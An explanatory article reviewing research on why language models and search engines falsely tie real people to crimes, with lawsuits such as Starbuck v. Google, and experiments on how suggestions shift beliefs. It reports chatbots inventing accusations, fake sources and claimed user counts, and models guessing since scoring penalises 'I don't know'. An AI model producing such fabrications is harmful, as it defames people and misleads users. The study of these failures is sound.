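### How a reporter's role gets lost

Experiments on simpler material show that such errors are plausible. In the Copperton experiment, for example, models learned that two names were associated without learning how they were related.

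Court reports make the relation especially easy to miss. Marrowby's name may appear once, above 600 words about a fraud, with only the word "By" to mark her as the writer. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. A model trained on thousands of crime stories would tend to supply a name for the accused, and the reporter's would be the only one available. This would explain Copilot's answers well, but nobody has tested it on Bernklau's articles.

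### When a common fact hides a rare one

A model can also combine true facts into a false one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe one way this happens, which they call knowledge overshadowing, in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. If two facts share most of their wording, the one that appears more often in training can suppress the other.

Researchers asked OLMo, an open model with seven billion parameters, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who fit "AI scientists" but not "female". In OLMo's public training data, the researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The count for women is evidently too low, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li, but a large imbalance is easy to believe.

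To control the imbalance, the team trained several models further on invented facts, such as where an event took place. For every example of the rare kind, the training set had 10, 25, 50 or 100 examples of a common kind with similar wording. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer to questions about the rare kind, and divided this by how often it gave that answer to questions where it was correct. If a model answers 90 per cent of the common questions correctly and wrongly gives the common answer to 45 per cent of the rare questions, its score is 50 per cent.

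The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on questions about places rose from 51 to 74 per cent as the imbalance increased from 10:1 to 100:1. On questions containing "not", such as who is *not* a renowned physicist, it rose from 73 to 83 per cent. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they are better at picking up the common pattern and applying it widely.

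In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random strings of tokens, so that the models had no other knowledge to draw on. The scores fitted a simple formula:

R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

R is the score described above, P is the number of common examples for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants estimated from the experiment. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of P adds the same amount to R. If going from 10 to 20 common examples adds five percentage points, going from 20 to 40 adds another five.

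The score also rose as the wording shared by the two facts got longer relative to the wording that tells them apart. The paper's example is "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with Kim Jong Un. Only "singer" rules him out, and the other six words all fit him. A byline is a more extreme case, because only the word "by" separates the reporter from the crimes described in an entire article. It is unknown whether the formula extends that far, because the researchers tested short sequences and models of up to 13 billion parameters, not newspaper articles or commercial chatbots.

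### A test on recent chatbots

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested whether newer models confuse real people. They paired scientists who had similar Wikipedia profiles and wrote a description that fitted both members of each pair. Then they added one fact that ruled out one of the two and asked the models which scientist the text described. Each of the 2,925 questions included only the two names and the description, and the models had no web access.

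| Model | Errors with less reasoning | Errors with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |

Random guessing would get half the questions wrong, so the worst result is close to chance. Gemini's rate may make it look more accurate than it is, because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions.

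The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. When a model chose wrongly between the two, it had still answered both separate questions correctly in 36 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the model and setting. In those cases, it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it to choose. This is roughly what we would expect from the overshadowing experiments.

Fame did not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. Models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply favoured famous names. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong 8.2 per cent of the time in those cases and 13.5 per cent in the others. The researchers suggest that errors come from associations between a person and a particular attribute,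 such as an award or institution. They couldn't check this against the training data, which the companies keep private. If they are right, how much of the text around Marrowby's name concerns fraud matters more than how often she is mentioned overall.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts about a person barely appear in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and his colleagues, derives a lower bound on errors for such facts, with birthdays as the main example. The argument has three steps.

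1. The facts that appear exactly once in a large sample give an estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear once, then about 20 per cent of the birthdays that come up next will be ones the data doesn't contain.
2. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a missing one from the others. If it has to judge whether a proposed date is right or wrong, it can do no better than toss a coin.
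3. Producing a correct answer is harder than judging one. The paper proves that the rate of errors in what a model writes is at least twice its rate of errors in judging, minus two corrections. Twice one half is one, so a model that names a missing birthday will nearly always be wrong.

The corrections are small if each question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for each birthday, and if the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its data. This gives the minimum error rate of 20 per cent for base models. Mistakes in the training text would probably raise the rate.

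A chatbot could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its later training often discourages this. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

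A model could easily fail to learn Marrowby's job, which may appear only on her staff profile, but that doesn't explain why it would call her a criminal. Everyone has a birthday, but most people have no criminal record, so a model that guessed the most common answer would describe her as law-abiding. Missing information can lead a model to guess, but something else, such as the word "fraud" beside her name, has to make it guess that she committed a crime.

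### Accurate pages and a false summary

Models usually make far fewer errors when they are given the facts. When Hu and colleagues supplied both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4 per cent of the time. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, models given sources as well as names correctly answered 87 to 100 per cent of the questions that compared names across languages or writing systems.

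In the scientist test, the researchers had already matched each profile to the right person. A search system has to find its own pages, partly using click data, and the model then has to work out whom each page is about. Bing's summary of the two Battles could have come from two accurate pages, one about each man. In Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that an ordinary search might have shown the two men's stories as separate results. The user might then have realised that they were different people, but the summary combined their stories.

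A model could find the right page about Keene and still attribute Hall's crimes to him, because any full account of Keene's life includes those crimes. Suppose a page reads, "Keene befriended Hall in prison. He is now serving a life sentence." A reader who knows the story understands that "he" is Hall, but if the model links "he" to Keene, its summary will contain the false claim. The error may have arisen this way, or the model may have relied on its pretraining instead of the page.

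A German court found a similar error in a case about companies. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) describes a 2026 injunction over an AI Overview that linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court concluded that the system had confused the publishers with other, disreputable companies and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages.

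### Scattered errors and a consistent rumour

Even accurate text can lead to false associations, and much of the web is inaccurate. Training might still favour the truth, because a question usually has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea with maths problems.

Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. For each problem, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution the program could have generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct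 solution 50 per cent of the total probability.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59 per cent against random errors and 49 per cent against the consistent false rule. Larger models, of up to three billion parameters, showed a similar pattern, with about 55 to 57 per cent against random errors and about 50 per cent against the consistent rule. Models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions in the main experiment, even over random errors.

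These effects are smaller than they first appeared. Earlier research usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, and on that measure the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87 per cent of the time. But when wrong answers take many forms, each gets only a share of their combined probability, so each looks weak even if the model gives wrong answers substantial probability in total. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper for this reason.

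When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models usually preferred the false solution. They did so in 72 per cent of comparisons when it made up 60 per cent of the data, and in 90 per cent when it made up 80 per cent. In another test, Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example by replacing every "France" with "Japan", and mixed them equally with the originals. Again the models showed no preference for the true version. The one exception among the maths experiments was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. The models preferred the correct solution in 56 per cent of those comparisons, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

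This suggests that a consistent rumour could mislead a model more easily than scattered mistakes. Suppose 100 pages describe Marrowby correctly and another 100 each accuse her of something different. Each accusation appears on only one page. If those 100 pages instead all claim that she took a bribe, that claim appears as often as the correct description, and if the rumour spreads to 400 pages, it appears four times as often.

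The arithmetic findings may not apply to people, though. Correct solutions follow rules that a model can learn from other problems, which may be why they had an advantage over random errors. Nothing in other people's biographies shows whether Marrowby took a bribe, so the truth about her might not have even that modest advantage. But real web pages contain clues that the maths problems lacked. A gossip forum reads differently from a court report, and a model might learn to give it less weight. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

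*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the idea that models use such clues. In a collection of labelled news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. The label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, which is not quite the same as a false claim. The researchers then trained a small model on sequences in which true statements appeared with true ones and false with false, and it learned to tell them apart. But "true" in that experiment meant the answer that appeared most often for a subject, so a rumour repeated more often than the facts would count as true.

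### Accusations with no obvious source

Popularity is a weaker explanation for the case of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker who is suing Google. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025, including claims of sexual assault, stalking, a shooting and a 2001 conviction for assault. Starbuck alleges that the tools also invented sources. These allegations come from his complaint, and the judge had to accept the facts in it when letting the case proceed. But Google does not contend that the statements are true.

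According to the complaint, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, nobody had accused Starbuck of such crimes before Google's AI did. If so, the model had no rumour to learn or trial coverage to misread. The stories also kept changing. One involved at least eight women, another a fictitious ex-wife, and another several women in the music industry. A model repeating a popular rumour would be more likely to produce the same story each time.

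A looser association might still have contributed. Nine of the 22 statements concern sexual offences, and articles about controversial public figures often discuss such accusations. A model that had begun a paragraph on Starbuck's controversies might have continued it with the kind of accusations those articles often contain. A leading question could also have prompted them, but the opinion doesn't list the questions.

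The claim that Starbuck took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol is easier to connect to popularity. It appears four times in the list, and he had sued Meta over a similar claim by its AI, according to Quinn Emanuel. Two companies' systems could have made the same mistake because a lot of text links conservative activists with the riot. News about the Meta lawsuit also put his name beside the riot before the first of the 22 statements.

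Neither side's explanation settles the matter. Reuters' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google for Libel by AI Chatbot* (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson attributed most of the claims to "hallucinations" by Bard, an earlier chatbot. But Google had folded Bard into Gemini in February 2024, eighteen months before the first statement on the list. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and to a deliberate political bias. Volokh doubts that such chatbot statements are evidence of anything, and a system that invents convictions could also invent a user count.

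An earlier case also seems to involve pure invention. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely named Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling from the foundation. Thorne suggests that Walters and the foundation were statistically linked because they have similar aims, and that this link caused the error. That could explain why his name came up, but not the accusation of embezzlement. Thorne's article also wrongly says that Walters won his case against OpenAI, which he later lost.

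Volokh, who follows these lawsuits, writes in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* that plaintiffs usually claim the accusation appears only in the AI's answer. This is difficult to prove because it is a claim about the entire web. Even if it is true, a plaintiff's name may still appear near words describing the crime. No page accused Bernklau of child abuse, but many pages presumably had his name near the words "child abuse".

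### How often does this happen?

No one seems to have published a figure for how often current chatbots falsely accuse real people of crimes. The error rates from the scientist test are the closest evidence, but they can't be converted into such a figure because Hu and colleagues deliberately chose people who are hard to tell apart, forced the models to pick one of two names and did not ask about crimes. The scientists also all had Wikipedia pages. Models have less text about private people, which should make errors more likely, but a chatbot may also decline to discuss someone it can't identify.

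Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often AI systems falsely accuse people. A post by Volokh on Reason's *Large Libel Models* page counts the eighth and ninth such legal claims in US courts, but few people check what chatbots tell others about them, and fewer can afford to sue. Some who do sue have an unusually clear loss. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google after an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender and he lost a concert, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

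Some developers test for the problem before releasing a model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes two tests. In one, the developers used a two-stage prompt about a nonexistent lawsuit to see whether the models would accept it as real. In the other, they looked for biographies of private people that were accurate enough to identify someone but wrong about their life. Results varied a lot by language and name. The models usually refused to write the biography, and most of the biographies they did write came with disclaimers or couldn't reasonably be linked to a real person. The models almost always rejected the false lawsuit, except in the one low-resource language tested (a language with little training text). The developers gave no percentages, and they released the models because these did better than other widely used open models.

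## Do these associations change what people believe?

An accusation in a search suggestion or a chatbot's answer does the most damage when someone believes it. But a reader who sees "ines marrowby fraud" and thinks Marrowby is a fraudster may have thought so already, and may have been looking for confirmation. A survey of search users can't show whether the suggestion caused the belief, because people choose their own searches. An experiment can, if researchers randomly assign people to see different versions of a page and then compare their answers. Most of these experiments study beliefs about groups rather than individuals.

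### Pictures of people at work

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, first checked whether image results vary with a country's gender inequality. In August 2021 they searched Google Images for "person" from 37 countries, in each country's main language, and counted the men and women in the first 100 results. The results tended to show more men in countries with more gender inequality, as measured by an index covering work, education, health and politics. The correlation was 0.47, and 0.50 when they repeated the search in 52 countries three months later. About 90 per cent of the people pictured were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland.

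The researchers then showed 130 Americans mock results pages for four jobs that few of them would know: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wig-maker). Nine in ten of the people pictured were men for some jobs, and half were men for the others. Beforehand, participants tended to guess that a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, they said a woman was more likely 58 per cent of the time for jobs with balanced pictures and 31 per cent for jobs with mostly male ones. When they chose between a male and a female applicant from photographs, they were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose the woman if the results page for that job had been balanced.

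Nearly all of the change came from the balanced pictures. The mostly male ones barely changed people's guesses, presumably because they matched what people already assumed. In a second experiment, with 137 people, one set of pictures was 90 per cent men and another was 70 per cent women. Both sets shifted the guesses, but the mostly female set shifted them about three times as far. In a third experiment, with 128 people, mostly female pictures also led participants to hire more women.

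These participants had almost no other evidence. If nine out of ten pictured perukers are men, it is sensible to guess that a peruker is a man. The guess misleads only because the researchers took that proportion from searches for "person" rather than searches for the jobs. Effects seem to be smaller for occupations that people know something about. A 2015 study by Kay and colleagues, described in *Representativeness and face-ism*, found that image results shifted people's perceptions of the gender balance in occupations by about 7 per cent.

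### Women in parliament

The share of women in a parliament is publicly recorded, so researchers can check both search results and people's beliefs against it. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova did both in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women’s Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (2026). In August 2023 they searched Google Images for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries, adding the word "person" to each chamber's name, and used software to classify the people in 6,363 images. Women made up 29.2 per cent of the people pictured for lower or single chambers and 28.1 per cent for upper chambers. Worldwide, women held 26.7 per cent of parliamentary seats. In a second audit, of 152,098 images from searches in 11 countries, the image shares were 22.5 and 27.0 per cent respectively.

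The share of women in Google's pictures was about right on average, but often wrong for a particular chamber. Women appeared significantly more often than their real share in 21 cases and less often in 20. In the results for the US Senate, the share of women was 5.8 percentage points too low.

The team then ran two experiments with 1,388 people in total. In the first, 304 Americans and 303 Britons spent at least 20 seconds looking at a mock results page on which either half or one-tenth of the politicians were women. Before and after, they estimated women's share of the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. Afterward, those who saw the mostly male page underestimated the share by 10.9 points on average, while those who saw the balanced page were almost exactly right. The balanced page showed a far higher share of women than the House of Representatives has, so people evidently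 combined what they saw with what they already knew.

The second experiment, with 781 Americans, also varied race. People who saw few women estimated women's share to be 11.5 points lower than people who saw a balanced page did, and those who saw few nonwhite politicians estimated the nonwhite share to be 10.6 points lower. This time nobody gave an estimate beforehand, so an earlier answer could not have influenced the later one.

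Rohrbach and colleagues also asked about women's chances of winning elections. The mostly male page in the first experiment lowered estimates of how many women hold seats, and the researchers calculate that this in turn lowered ratings of women's chances by 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to +5. This effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the page lowered the estimates, because they assigned the pages at random but not the estimates. A person who is pessimistic about women in politics may give low answers to both questions.

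The pages in the experiments were also much more skewed than Google's. Women made up 10 per cent of the people shown, compared with nearly 30 per cent in the first audit. The experiments are good evidence of what very unrepresentative results would do, but the audits suggest that such results are not typical.

### Search suggestions and votes

Autocomplete suggestions have received less attention than pictures. The Royal Society's *How search engines affect the information we find* (2022) noted very little research on how they affect users. The best-known experiments are by Robert Epstein, an American psychologist who told a US Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. His 2023 written testimony, *America's Digital Shield*, includes a study of five experiments on what he calls the search suggestion effect. *Computers in Human Behavior*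 published the study in 2024.

Four of the experiments measured only clicks. In the largest, 1,126 people chose from lists of four search suggestions about Tim Kaine and Mike Pence, the 2016 vice-presidential candidates, or typed their own. When a list included "scandal", people chose it 45 per cent of the time, and more often when it was near the top. Their existing views also influenced their choices. Liberals chose "scandal" 49 per cent of the time for Pence, a Republican, and 30 per cent for Kaine, a Democrat, while conservatives chose it 24 per cent of the time for Pence and 51 per cent for Kaine.

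In another experiment, 302 people chose a negative suggestion 51 per cent of the time from a list of two but only 23 per cent of the time from a list of eight. The participants had no question of their own and had to choose something, whereas real users often ignore the list. Epstein cites an estimate that people click a suggestion in about 23 per cent of their searches.

The fifth experiment measured the voting preferences of 340 Americans who knew little about Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. They read a short biography of each candidate, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes on a simulated search engine and then answered again. Three of the four groups first had to click a search suggestion about one candidate. If the suggestion was positive, the results put pages favouring that candidate first; if it was negative, they put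 pages favouring the opponent first. The fourth group went straight to results that favoured one candidate.

| Suggestions before the results | Participants | Change in the number choosing the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | +39.6% |
| Four positive | 91 | +48.9% |
| Four negative | 82 | −40.5% |
| Three positive, one negative | 84 | −7.5% (not significant) |

The group without suggestions shifted almost as far as the group with four positive ones, so the search results could account for most of the effect. The suggestions mattered because they determined which results people got. No group saw suggestions followed by neutral results, so the experiment can't show whether reading a negative suggestion changes anyone's mind by itself. A real search for "Pence scandal" would also bring up pages about scandals, so suggestions could plausibly influence people this way, though how much depends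 on how one-sided the real results are.

Epstein concludes that manipulating suggestions could turn a 50/50 split among undecided voters into more than 90/10. He gets this figure by adding the shifts in two separate groups, 39.6 and 48.9 per cent, though neither group saw a negative suggestion. On the study's measure, an increase of 48.9 per cent would turn 50 votes out of 100 into about 74. His estimate that biased suggestions and results might have shifted between 1.48 million and 2 million votes in 2016 also requires extrapolating from a single session about unfamiliar foreign politicians to months of an American campaign.

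Researchers disagree about why biased search results change people's views. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, reported a shift of 39.0 per cent in a replication, part of a project with 3,600 participants in 39 countries. Epstein attributes such shifts to people's learned trust in whatever ranks highest. But Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, found that the order of results may not be the cause, and that people may instead adopt the view that appears in most of the pages they read.

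### The claim about repeated exposure

People see suggestions many times a day, so small effects could add up. Jhaver states in *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) that repeated exposure to biased autocompletes tends to shift people's attitudes in the direction of the bias. The article cites no study for this, and its own research is interviews with 20 search users about moderation. The claim may be based on two sets of experiments, but neither tested it.

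Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, analysed 528 undecided American voters who searched for Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in May 2016. The number favouring the candidate whom the results supported rose by 14.3 per cent after one search, 20.2 per cent after two and 22.6 per cent after three. Repetition increased the effect, although the third search added less than the second. However, the experiment used biased search results rather than biased search suggestions, and three searches are a poor substitute for months of ordinary use. Participants also answered the same questions after every search, which may have revealed the study's purpose.

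The first search had a much smaller effect here than the searches about Abbott and Gillard, perhaps because these participants already knew both candidates well, rating their familiarity at about 8 out of 10. The same article cites critics who question its measure of votes, and others who argue that the many other influences on voters could easily overwhelm the effect of biased search results.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, the other possible source, is about a different kind of autocomplete. It describes two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about social issues while a language model that the researchers had biased towards one side offered to finish their text. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the model's position, and most were unaware of the influence. According to Scientific American, attitudes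 shifted even among people who didn't use any of the suggested text.

This is better evidence than Epstein's that reading a suggestion can be enough to persuade, because no search results followed it. But "ines marrowby fraud" doesn't give readers a reason to change their minds, the way a passage opposing the death penalty can, or even specify what Marrowby is supposed to have done. These experiments don't establish that repeated search suggestions shift attitudes, though they may well do so.

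### When people object to a suggestion

Companies and auditors often ask people to judge whether a suggestion is harmful, which is easier than measuring its effect on beliefs. Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020), in *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, studied these judgements in experiments with online workers. They varied the text a user had typed, what the user might be looking for and the list of suggestions. Some suggestions seemed problematic on their own, and others only in response to particular text. For example, "famous fraudsters" is a harmless search, but it looks like an accusation when suggested to someone typing "is ines marrowby". The researchers warn that companies may miss suggestions that are problematic only in context because of how they collect ratings.

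Ratings of how offensive a suggestion is are a poor guide to whether people believe it. Some readers may object to a suggestion because they know it is false, while those who believe it may see nothing wrong with it. A suggestion that most people find offensive could therefore mislead fewer people than one that few object to.

### Evidence about named individuals

The experiments on named people used politicians and measured clicks or votes. None showed people an accusation about a private person and asked whether they believed it. For individuals, the evidence is mostly testimony about lost work and damaged reputations, much of it from lawsuits. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac's lost concert is one of the clearer examples, because it suggests that somebody acted on the false AI summary. But testimony can't show how often readers believe such claims. People who saw an accusation and dismissed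 it have no reason to come forward, and someone who loses a job offer may never learn that the employer looked her up.

Private people could be more vulnerable than politicians. A stranger who looks up Marrowby knows as little about her as the experiment's participants knew about perukers, so one word beside her name could strongly affect what the stranger believes. But the stranger can also click through to her articles and learn that she is a reporter. Nobody has measured the net effect.

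There is little evidence from outside the laboratory for groups either. The main figure is the drop in searches about whether Jews are evil after Google removed the suggestion, which measures what people typed rather than what they believed. According to the summary of *Hidden hate* (2019), a report on antisemitic searches by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, heavy media coverage of Jews or Israel can increase such searches even when the coverage is positive. A change in news coverage could therefore have made the removal's effect look larger or smaller than it was.

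### Which parts of the loop have evidence?

For the full feedback loop to operate through belief, a system must learn an association from its data and display it, some users must come to believe it, and those users must then search, click or write differently. The system must also learn from what they do. Several studies cover more than one of these steps, but none covers them all:

| Steps studied | Evidence | What is missing |
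|---|---|---|
| Society to output, and output to belief | Vlasceanu and Amodio; Rohrbach and colleagues | Participants' answers did not return to any search engine's data |
| Suggestion to click to results to voting preference | Epstein's fifth experiment | The simulated engine did not learn from the clicks |
| Existing views to clicks | Epstein's "scandal" lists | The views were there before the suggestions |
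| Suggestion to later searches | Removal of "are Jews evil" | Beliefs, and a comparison group |
| Recommendations to choices to retrained system | The simulation with film ratings | Real users and their beliefs |

The step from a new belief to new data is the least studied. It could be weak even if the other steps are strong, because a person can believe a rumour about Marrowby and never search for it again. But the loop can also continue without belief, as it did when people looked up the bribe after reading her denial.

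## What can be changed in the data and in training?

A developer can interrupt a feedback loop before the system learns from it by changing which searches, clicks or pages count as evidence. If the system has already learned a false association, the developer can try to remove it through further training. Few of these remedies involve checking whether a claim about a person is true.

### Cleaning the query log

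If a search engine counts every search equally, one persistent person can count many times. Counting distinct users reduces this advantage. If someone with 20 accounts searches for "ines marrowby bribe" 100 times from each, the raw log gains 2,000 searches, but the count of users rises by only 20. An engine could also require a minimum number of different people to search for a name before it suggests anything. With a minimum of 50 people a month, a name that gets 40 searches a month would bring up no suggestions, which would protect a private person with little inconvenience to anyone else.

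Counting users instead of searches doesn't help when many people are sincerely curious. After Marrowby denied the bribe, 2,500 different people looked it up, and each of them would still count. So would each paid worker. The engine also has to recognise the same person across searches, which means keeping more personal data. Search companies don't appear to have published a test of how much counting users would change their suggestions.

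The engine can also discount sudden bursts of searches. Suppose the 2,000 searches for the bribe before the denial came in at 200 a week, and the 2,500 afterwards all came in one week. If the engine counts at most twice the usual weekly number, it adds only 400 of them. "Bribe" then has 2,400 searches and stays in third place, behind "husband" with 2,500 and "age" with 3,000. Spreading fake searches evenly over several months would get around this rule.

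Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft charted Google searches for the American politician Maxine Waters and the commentator Tucker Carlson over 18 months. Derogatory searches jumped when either was in the news, and often overtook neutral ones when the news was unfavourable. A search engine that ranks suggestions by recent searches can keep showing a derogatory one until the spike falls outside the period it counts. The researchers recommend that moderators check for trolling when searches change suddenly, because it is often unclear whether a spike comes from a coordinated campaign or from many people who dislike someone.

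Discounting every burst would also hide real news. Hazen and colleagues suggest that an engine might allow an offensive suggestion while its subject is in the news, so people can find the reporting. This is nearly the opposite of a discount, and it would have put "bribe" at the top of Marrowby's list in the week of her denial.

### Suggestions from web text

A search engine can also stop using queries as the source of its suggestions. In *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, Hiemstra tested the clickable text of links instead, as described earlier. Once people had typed two words, link text predicted their searches better than a query log did, and the gap grew slightly with longer openings. After five words, link text scored 0.443 and the log 0.366. For short openings, link text needed about one more letter to do as well as the log.

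These scores measure how well each method predicted what AOL's users went on to type. If some users typed gossip, a method earned points for suggesting it. The scores show that link text could replace a query log for longer queries, but not whether its suggestions are more truthful.

Hiemstra kept only phrases that appeared at least 15 times, which removes some one-off accusations but doesn't vet the remaining phrases. He proposes using spam scores and PageRank to choose better text, but those measure a page's standing, and a well-regarded newspaper might still link to one of Marrowby's stories with the words "Ines Marrowby fraud trial". To vet the text properly, someone would have to check what it implies about people. Hiemstra also expects that links might be slower than queries to reflect new events, which would delay useful suggestions along with rumours.

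### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Position bias has a more exact remedy. Dividing a result's clicks by the chance that users see its slot cancels that part of the click formula. In the earlier example, Marrowby's fraud story got 180 clicks in a slot that 90 per cent of users saw, and her staff profile got 90 clicks in a slot that 45 per cent saw:

- fraud story: 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200
- staff profile: 90 ÷ 0.45 = 200

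The corrected counts are equal, as they should be for two equally attractive results. In the version where the profile was more attractive, the correction raises its 158 clicks from second place to about 350, compared with 200 for the story, so the engine would now move the profile to the top.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, developed this weighting into a method for training a ranking system. It requires only the visibility of each slot relative to the others, which they estimate by swapping results in a small share of searches. If the fraud story gets 180 clicks in first place and 90 in second, the second slot is half as visible as the first.

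They tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They estimated that the least visible position was about 12 per cent as visible as the top one. They then trained a ranking system on 21 days of clicks, and it did significantly better with users than the engine's hand-built ranking.

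The weighting can make results from small datasets unreliable. A click in a slot that users see 12 per cent of the time counts as more than eight clicks, so a few accidental ones can distort the result. In simulations with little data, ignoring position bias worked better than correcting it. Engineers can limit the weights, but this leaves some position bias in place. The method also learns from many different searches, so it doesn't need many clicks from searches for Marrowby's name.

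Another problem arises if the results never change places. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analysed a common design that has one component for a page's relevance and another for its position. The system adds the two scores to predict clicks during training, but later ranks pages by relevance alone. If the fraud story is always first and the profile always second, it is impossible to tell from any amount of data whether the story's extra clicks come from its position or its appeal. The engine has to swap them sometimes, or have data on similar pages in both positions. Even then, if the model describes users' behaviour imperfectly, the way the old system ranked pages can amplify the model's errors.

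### A better count of the wrong thing

The correction has been disappointing on real data. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions on records from a Baidu dataset of 1.2 billion search sessions. It trained models on clicks and compared their rankings with experts' ratings of pages for 6,985 queries. The corrected models consistently predicted clicks better than uncorrected ones, but their rankings were little or no better by the experts' ratings. An old formula based on matching words, which used no clicks, ranked pages better than every model trained on clicks.

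Position bias was strong in the Baidu data, so its absence can't explain the result. One possible reason is that the experts also rated pages that were far less relevant than the ones users had seen. Users and experts may also want different things. The researchers caution that Baidu may not represent other search engines. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) points out that most such methods have been tested on synthetic data, and proposes adding a weight for each query to the existing weight for each position.

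If users looking up Marrowby really do prefer the fraud story to her profile, and experts don't, the corrected click counts will still keep the story first. Joachims and colleagues prove that accidental clicks don't change which ranking is best, provided people are more likely to click a relevant result than an irrelevant one. That condition can fail for a popular rumour. If many people really want to read the rumour, the engine needs evidence other than clicks, such as human raters' judgements, to rank it lower.

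Recommenders have a similar limit. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each rating with its percentile among the ratings the same item had received, which reduces the advantage of popular items with many top marks. Across six recommendation methods and four datasets, the change made exposure more even with a negligible loss of accuracy. More even exposure could help Marrowby's profile, which people rarely click, but it would also help any lie about her that gets few clicks.

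Companies may also have little incentive to use such methods. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven large technology companies, and found that these practitioners struggled to make time for fairness work. The article also cites studies in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations to corrected ones, even when they knew about the bias.

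### What filters remove from training text

Developers of language models can remove harmful pages before pretraining. The simplest filter discards text that contains any word on a list. Others use classifiers to score passages for toxicity or quality.

To find out whom these filters affect, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tried seven of them on web pages collected in August 2024. They identified about 128,000 mentions of people in each of five samples, and used public databases to sort the people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their study covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed:

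| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
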